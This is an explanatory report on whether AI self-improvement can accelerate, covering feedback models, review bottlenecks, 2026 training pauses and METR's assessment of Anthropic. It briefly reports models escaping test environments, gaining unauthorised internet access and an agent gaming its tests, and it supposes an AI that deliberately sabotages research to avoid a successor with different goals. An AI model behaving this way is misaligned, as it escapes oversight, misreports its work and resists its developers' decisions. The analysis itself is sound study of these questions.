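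Choosing an idea and writing the code for it is mostly thought, so it should take less time as AI gets faster. The time spent on experiments should fall less. A better researcher may need fewer or smaller experiments, but each still runs at the speed of the chips. Training has the same limit, and its calculations have to run partly in sequence, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. An AI can run thousands of automatic tests in parallel, but it can't speed up human review, and some faults show up only after weeks of use.

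Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement. This delay doesn't have to lengthen each round of improvement, because a company can use the model for its own research before releasing it.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, whereas infinite growth would require training runs to get shorter. Epoch expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Beyond that length, a company would do better to start later, with better chips and algorithms.

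The best length for a training run depends on how fast those chips and algorithms improve. If waiting a year makes each day of training *g* times as effective, a simple calculation gives a best length of 1/ln *g* years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 4 and the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved threefold every five weeks, the best length would be about a month. Faster research would give companies a reason to shorten their training runs, even though runs have recently been getting longer.

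### Retraining compared with changing the harness

Forethought asked whether the need to retrain would stop software progress from accelerating. It started from a very rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent longer.

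Retraining makes more difference to more extreme forecasts. If one doubling would have doubled the pace without retraining, two are needed with it. The delay is also longer if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, software becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if the first run lasted 100 days, and 10 months if it lasted 30 days.

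These calculations still reach infinity because they let training time keep falling towards zero. They also assume that developers can keep spreading training over enough chips. Ord instead expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end the approach to infinity early. But Forethought's main conclusion, that retraining delays acceleration without preventing it, doesn't depend on what happens close to infinity.

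Harness edits avoid this delay. If each round takes four hours, about 500 rounds would fit in the time of one three-month training run. But the Darwin Gödel Machine improved only slightly per round, and Ord expects any loop that changes only the harness to run out of improvements quickly, because the harness is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

A company can run both kinds of loop at once, so the whole process has no single generation time. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers.

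### When a delayed gain reproduces itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the wait into the equation for progress:

d*x*/d*t* = *b* *f*(*x*) e^(Φ(*x*(*t* − *τ*)))

Here *x* measures research capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. *b* is the baseline speed of research, and *f*(*x*) falls as further progress gets harder. Φ is the boost that AI gives to research. It depends on AI's capability a time *τ* earlier, because improvements take that long to reach a working successor.

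Three quantities determine whether a small extra improvement grows or fades as it goes around the loop:

- The recursive gain *a* is how much a rise in capability would increase later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, *χ*, is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment. The realized gain is *χa*.
- Frontier hardness, *σ*, is how much the same rise in capability makes further progress harder.

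The improvement grows over successive rounds if *R* = *χa*/*σ* is greater than 1. Suppose a small advance could make research 3 per cent more productive, half of this benefit reaches the next system, and the advance also makes further progress 2 per cent harder. The realized gain is 1.5 per cent, so *R* is 0.75 and the improvement shrinks with each round. If the whole benefit reached the next system, *R* would be 1.5. With constant values and no delay, this is the same threshold as *r* = *λ*/*β* > 1 in the version of Jones's equation where AI does all the research.

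The delay *τ* doesn't appear in the condition, just as the length of a round doesn't affect whether Yudkowsky's *k* is above 1. It limits only how fast the effect can build up, and the maximum rate is ln *R*/*τ*. With a delay of six months, the extra progress takes at least six months to double if *R* = 2 and at least 3.6 years if *R* = 1.1. More researchers or chips can bring the process closer to this maximum rate, but they can raise the maximum only if they also increase *R* or shorten the delay.

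Burtsev simulated several values of *a* with the same six-month delay. Capability starts at 0 and has a fixed limit of 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly competent AI, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The highest values of *R* follow from his formula.

| Recursive gain *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
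| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the baseline to put AGI in 2050, assumed the six-month delay, and had no data to determine the recursive gain, the closure or the hardness. But the simulations do show that a six-month delay in the loop doesn't guarantee people six months to react. In the last row, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than a single delay, because research is already benefiting from large gains made in the months before.

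In every row with feedback, *R* falls to zero as capability approaches the fixed limit, because progress keeps getting harder there. A new kind of AI might move the limit and start another burst. In the second row, feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years even though *R* never comes near 1.

Burtsev argues that researchers could measure the parts of *R* directly. They would need to estimate how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, how much of that benefit reaches the next system, how long this takes, and how quickly progress gets harder. Benchmark curves aren't enough, because heavy spending can produce a steep curve while *R* is below 1, and progress may look ordinary when *R* has just passed 1.

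A measurement at one company could also miss part of the loop. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work and get another 0.4 from each other's improvements. Together they have an *R* of 1.1, so an improvement can keep growing as it passes between them, although neither company could sustain that growth alone.

### How much of the 2008 claim survives

Long delays between improvements are a stronger objection to the fastest form of FOOM than to slower ones. The self-editing program that Yudkowsky described in 2008 might have finished a round in seconds. If each large gain needs a three-month training run, ten runs in a row take two and a half years. A runaway lasting hours or weeks would then need much shorter training, one enormous gain, or gains that involve no retraining, such as Yudkowsky's example of an AI taking over other people's computers.

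A minimum length for each round counts less against runaway growth over a few years. Ord describes a possible path where growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential once they can't get any shorter, and then levels off near some limit on ability. He notes that even without further acceleration, AI research running at ten times its old speed would make a decade's worth of progress each year.

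The exponential phase in this sketch also depends on each round improving AI by the same percentage. If every three-month round adds 50 per cent, a thousandfold rise takes about 17 rounds, or a little over four years. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential even though the rounds stay the same length, and if it keeps falling, growth slows. There is a limit to how much a population can grow in a generation, but nobody has identified a comparable limit to how much better one AI model can be than the last.

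A minimum round length therefore isn't enough to make steady progress likely, because the gain per round must also stay roughly constant. Long rounds don't make growth stall, either. At *R* = 1.5, an improvement keeps growing even if each round takes ten years, and it stalls only if *R* later falls below 1.

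## Mechanisms that slow improvement as it speeds up

A negative feedback that grew stronger as AI improved faster could keep progress fairly steady even if returns to research didn't happen to diminish at the right rate. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Goetz to name one that wasn't just diminishing returns and that an AI wouldn't remove. Goetz partly answered, and AI companies have since encountered possible examples that neither man discussed.

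### Systems that grow as complicated as they can bear

Goetz wrote that more capable cultures sustained more complexity, so their problems became more complicated too. He imagined a tribesman who hears what technology and government will one day do and wrongly supposes that they will solve every problem. He expected AI's problems to grow in the same way. A system would expand until it could barely manage itself, and its actions would then have consequences it couldn't predict. A smarter AI would build something more complicated and soon run into the same difficulties.

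Growing complexity could slow an AI's improvement because the number of possible interactions between a program's parts grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 20 parts has 190. If an AI has to check every pair, it needs about four times the ability to manage twice as many parts.

So far this is only diminishing returns, because the difficulty depends on the system's size and not on how fast it grew. It becomes negative feedback on speed if haste adds complexity, for example when programmers take shortcuts that make every later change to the code harder.

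*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that accumulated complexity slows improvement. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. When developers started using AI tools, their output rose by about 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Accumulated complexity would explain the difference, but so would the older repositories' older technology.

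*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that as an AI training process becomes more finely tuned, it gets harder to find a change that doesn't interfere with earlier ones. The post also suggests that some principle of complexity might make it increasingly hard to raise intelligence much beyond the human level.

A capable AI would have good reason to simplify its own software, and training a new model from scratch discards any convoluted structure the old one had learned. Goetz's argument depends on the AI continuing to use its extra ability to make more complicated designs, which he inferred from human societies and didn't show for AI. Complexity probably slows improvement, but it is a weak answer to Yudkowsky's challenge.

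### Output that outruns review

Human checking is a better candidate. Suppose people must approve every change to an AI system and can check 100 changes a month, and each approved change makes the system 0.1 per cent better. The system then improves by about 10.5 per cent a month, whether the AI proposes 100 changes or a million. This growth is steadily exponential, and it doesn't require returns to follow one exact law. The growth rate rises only if the changes become more valuable or the reviewers get faster.

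This works only if people refuse changes that nobody has checked. In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set its engineers a target of doubling their output with AI within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
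| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged into the company's code | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by only about two-thirds. If the company had still required such a comment on the same share of pull requests, and reviewers had written no more than they did, total output could also have risen by only about two-thirds. Output tripled because the company let a larger share of pull requests go without a written human comment.

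He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study didn't measure the value of the extra code. The main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output about 1.46-fold, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

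Public AI research code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17 per cent of pull requests by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such traces, and the review rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people directing many AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written pull requests.

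*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of them without commenting. Agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments.

AI review could remove this bottleneck if it were good enough. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI review had eliminated the difficulty of handling so many changes, though this may be because people with the most changes to review are the most likely to use it. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code.

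Human review can slow the loop only where someone is willing to accept the delay. In the company studied by He and colleagues, people chose to relax review because they wanted the output.

### Learning from flawed signals

A faster loop also produces more AI-written text, some of which ends up in the training data of later models. A toy example shows why this could be a problem. A program draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to their mean and variance, then draws 100 numbers from the new curve and repeats the process. The variance, a measure of spread, is calculated here as the average squared distance from the mean. It shrinks by an average of 1 per cent each round, so only about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. In a language model, rare words and unusual facts would disappear first.

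In the toy example, if 10 of the 100 numbers in every round come from the original curve, the variance settles only about 5 per cent below its true value. Developers can also keep human text in the training data and discard AI output that fails a check. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that letting a model make several attempts and choose the best might produce data better than its usual work. A commenter on the post compared this to mathematicians learning from one another's proofs. This works as long as there is a way to tell good proofs from bad ones. A more capable AI could therefore probably avoid model collapse in mathematics and programming, but it would find this harder in fields where the only check is a slow experiment.

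Flawed tests are a harder problem to fix. An AI that tries thousands of changes and keeps the highest scorers will also keep some that were merely lucky. If the real effects of changes average zero and vary as much as the measurement errors, about half of any measured gain is real, on average. If the real effects become ten times smaller while the errors stay the same size, only about 1 per cent is real.

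Repeating the test can show that a gain was luck, but it won't reveal a trick that raises the score every time. Both problems appeared in some of the 2026 experiments described earlier. Two of the models in METR's speedrun study reported gains that were only noise, and Weco AI's research agent still cheated often after its rewrites.

Gaming slows real progress because each false gain uses computing power and becomes the starting point for further work. The waste may grow as the search gets faster, since the AI tries more changes against the same test. An AI that wanted to improve would try to build better tests. But an AI rewarded in training for high scores might not have that aim, and greater ability would help it find subtler tricks. Capability alone therefore doesn't stop gaming from slowing progress, although Weco's result suggests that a measure the agent can't manipulate reduces the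 effect.

### An AI's own reasons to hold back

An AI might also decide not to build a better successor. If it can't be sure the successor will share its goals, building one could be as risky for the AI as it is for people. The larger the improvement, the harder it is to predict the successor's goals, so this caution would slow rapid improvement the most.

This caution may not slow improvement much. Suppose a successor with the same goals would achieve them ten times as well as the present AI, while one with different goals would achieve none of them. Building a successor is then worthwhile for the AI if the chance that its goals carry over is above 10 per cent. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that someone else will otherwise build a successor with different goals, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. The AI would also have a strong incentive to learn how to pass on its goals, and success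 would remove its reason for caution.

Companies, not AIs, currently decide when to train the next model. An AI that objected would have to refuse to do the research or deliberately do it badly. Changes to the harness also carry less risk for the AI, since the model stays the same. Nobody knows how much this kind of reluctance would slow a real system.

Goetz thought that AI might put effort into things other than becoming more intelligent, and that this could slow self-improvement considerably. If AI always spends half its effort elsewhere, growth is slower but follows the same law. The law changes if the share of effort spent on research falls as AI improves. In Jones's equation with *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.6, growth is faster than exponential, with an exponent of 1.2. If each doubling of efficiency also cuts the research share by about 16 per cent, the exponent falls to 1 and growth is only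 exponential. After a thousandfold improvement, the research share would still be about 18 per cent of its original value.

This partly answers Yudkowsky's challenge, because an AI has no reason to remove a limit that comes from its own priorities. But more intelligence is useful for almost any goal, so an AI might put off its other projects while improvement still took little effort. Goetz guessed that it would spend much of its effort on research at first, so the issue might not affect whether people could keep up.

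### Institutions and the pauses of 2026

Yudkowsky gave human bureaucracy as an example of negative feedback and thought it wouldn't hold back an AI. But an AI that depends on a company's chips is still subject to the company's decisions, however sensible its own incentives are. A commenter on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* who worked at OpenAI expected deliberate human slowness to be the main limit on takeoff speed. He attributed this slowness partly to red tape and excessive caution, and partly to a correct belief that going fast is dangerous.

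In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model got out of its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in part of the training, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Reuters reported in September that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had also shelved a new model planned for release in October.

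These pauses fit the definition of negative feedback, because more capable models caused incidents that led the company to slow down. But the pauses were short. Even if all progress had stopped for 11 days, the company would have lost only 3 per cent of a year.

AI may also have helped to shorten the September pause. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found before resuming training. A more capable AI can therefore shorten such pauses legitimately, by speeding up the safety work. It might also evade the controls. METR and the safety group Redwood Research separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had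 not verified the fixes.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The slowdown did not follow an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. This shift in effort slows improvement much as Goetz suggested, except that people chose to make it.

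In another experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for much more capable models, initially 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

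A fixed wait between models slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one. If each new model takes six months, a 90-day wait lengthens the round by about half. If AI cut development to two weeks, the same wait would make each round more than seven times as long and limit developers to about four rounds a year at most. This is the kind of brake Yudkowsky asked for, if people can enforce it. Developers could still improve the harness around an older model, and they might divide a large advance into steps too small for the rule to cover.

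### Whether companies can slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, partly in response to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

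A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by about as much as its lead. If it is one month ahead and pauses for six weeks, a rival overtakes it after a month. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So even a joint American slowdown would have a limited effect unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

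OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for common safety rules on 30 November. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the article on the slowdown, says that OpenAI would measure this partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. These differences would make a common limit difficult to enforce.

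The same article reports several objections to slowing down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which earns money from building AI infrastructure, disagreed that the industry needs to slow down, and Donald Trump was also sceptical. In 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok thought this accusation implausible because companies usually capture regulators slowly and privately, while the debate about AI is public. Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to slow down could count as collusion. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal.

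Some critics think the proposals are too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports binding rules but doubts that mandatory audits would stop a company determined to get around them. He also argues that companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is a reason not to rely on voluntary pacing, since companies' conflicting incentives can weaken it even if the AI does nothing to remove it.

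## How strong the feedback loop is in 2026

How much these brakes matter depends on how strongly AI now speeds up its own development. AI companies published many figures on this in 2026, and in November METR released an outside assessment based on one company's internal data. All of them show that AI helps with AI research, but they differ widely on how much. Even a large speed-up today wouldn't prove that the loop could keep accelerating without more money, chips and people.

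### Two effects that have to add up to more than 1

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the parts of the loop into one condition. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of the technology rises with its level while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. In their model, better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways. Existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, whether humans or AI are searching. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search.

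They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. In the notation of Jones's equation, their condition is

(1 − *β*) + *λuv* > 1

The first term is the direct effect of existing discoveries. In the second term, *v* is the rise in AI capability from 1 per cent better algorithms, *u* is the rise in research effort from 1 per cent more capability, and *λ* is the rise in the speed of discovery from 1 per cent more effort. The left side is the growth exponent *p*, so the threshold is the same as before.

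Suppose *β* is 0.6, *λ* is 0.8 and *v* is 1. If *u* is 0.5, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.4, and growth slows. If *u* is 1, they are 0.4 and 0.8, and growth accelerates. The outcome depends on how strongly research responds to better AI, regardless of whether people still take part. An AI that only assists people could meet the condition if each improvement made it a much better assistant, and an AI that did all the research could fail to meet it if ideas ran out quickly.

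Subtracting the direct effect from both sides and dividing by *β* gives a form that is easier to test:

*ruv* > 1

Here *r* is again the returns to research, *λ*/*β*. This version assumes that people, AI and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, so that estimates based on human research also apply to research by AI.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues took *r* to be 1 because they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across past models, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency would do the same.

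When *r* is 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. That requires effort to grow at a continuous rate of about 15 per cent per point. A point is a small step, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual gain, they started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold rise.

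Putting other numbers into the same formula shows how much depends on the survey:

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | *r* needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 15.5% | 1.0 |

The first two rows match the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very probably too high. Even if that figure were accurate, research effort would have risen by less, because more productive staff still share the same chips for their experiments. The 16 points also came from a different model than the one in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview.

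Other uncertainties could reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models at 1.89, slightly more than a fourfold rise would require. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of development are included. With that figure and the same growth in effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain.

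Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last six points, the recent gain would be about 23 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Their 9 per cent is therefore a better guide to the average since early 2025 than to the strength of the loop in late 2026.

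The calibration leaves out a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run AI with less compute. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, who might find further savings. In principle, the two loops together could pass the threshold even if the main loop alone falls short. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's speedrun study soon stopped finding improvements however much they spent.

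In a note for METR, where they work, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They listed several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Faster algorithms without broader ability

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to the abilities that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which matters for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability affects whether algorithms improve faster and faster.

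Broad capability could keep rising at its old pace while algorithmic progress accelerates, if each improvement in algorithms added less to it than the last. Suppose algorithmic efficiency takes eight months to double, then four months, then two, and these doublings add 4 points, 2 points and 1 point to broad capability. Broad capability then rises by half a point a month throughout.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics, and they expect much slower progress in messier fields.

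Anthropic regularly tests its models on a narrow ability of this kind. According to its *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

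The result improved about 17-fold in 11 months, but AI research did not speed up nearly that much. Anthropic had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the model never had to decide what was worth studying. The starting code also had more room for improvement than code that engineers have already tuned for the largest training runs.

Anthropic also tried a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company scored the supervision by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did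 not carry over cleanly to full-size models, as would be expected of a narrow gain.

Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system used only to raise benchmark scores that discovers how to make models learn from far fewer examples. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good. He thinks a persistent and highly capable system can find many easy gains in both. This is plausible for tuning training code, but less convincing for research directions that take months to test and have no agreed way to score the results.

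### What the companies can count

Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Companies have therefore published whatever they can count, such as lines of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures only the quantity of code and not its quality.

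In an argument similar to Amdahl's law, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, says that an engineer who used to spend half her time on work other than coding could at most double her output if that work were a strict bottleneck. The eightfold rise therefore means that either the bottleneck is not strict or much of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write. Anthropic gives some support to the second explanation, as its staff now use Claude for exploratory tools and long-delayed repairs that nobody would otherwise have got round to.

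Surveys come closer to measuring productivity, but they are unreliable. The fourfold figure in the calibration matches the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised another staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

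By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If research effort had doubled while capability rose by less than 4.5 points, the loop would have passed the threshold in the calibration. But METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and a twelvefold gain in self-reported individual productivity doesn't imply that the company as a whole works twelve times as fast.

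Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, but Anthropic had selected 129 moments when the researcher was about to go off course. A model could therefore win most of the comparisons and still make worse decisions than the researcher over a whole project. The comparison is more useful for measuring change between models.

Anthropic has also charted how much of its research work AI leads. The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the tasks in the chart, but completes none autonomously.

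### METR's investigation at Anthropic

None of those figures directly measures how fast the models are improving. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied data on benchmark results (including those for unreleased models), training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

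METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so the company had made about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. Other ways of analysing the data gave different answers:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 per cent range 1.5–2.8) |
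| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3–3) |
| Range across METR's methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

The evidence for acceleration is much stronger when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October, make that argument hard to sustain. The gap between public and internal models may explain why Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of acceleration.

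METR's estimate surprised some close observers. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index is based on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the estimate would soon be too low if AI took over more of the research and sped it up further.

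Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He also promised an analysis from Anthropic.

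### Why rising spending confuses the picture

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because the condition requires outside inputs to stay fixed, and AI companies have been adding researchers, chips and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company that ran a hundred times as many agents might speed up its research even if the agents were no better.

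METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the model's abilities, but he thought it was too early to tell with only one data point.

Training compute was still growing, however, and the progress that comes from it doesn't depend on better algorithms. If half of the earlier progress came from larger training runs, and that half continued at the same rate while the total pace doubled, progress from everything else must have tripled. Algorithmic research may therefore have accelerated more than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

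METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI sped up the company's progress by about 60 per cent. This is a large effect for a whole company, though far smaller than the gains its staff report in their own work. One would expect this difference if experiments, training runs and decisions don't speed up as much as coding.

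The 60 per cent figure still combines the effect of better AI with the effect of running more of it. To separate the two, a company could give similar teams the same budget and different models, then compare their progress. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published such a comparison.

Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now requires more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Progress could still accelerate while investors and customers keep paying, but the rising costs suggest that some of the recent speed-up would disappear if budgets stopped growing.

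### Short tasks and large forecasts

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects that AI will eventually improve itself autonomously, but doubts this will lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. One of his reasons is that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI capability should speed up further research less than the previous gain did.

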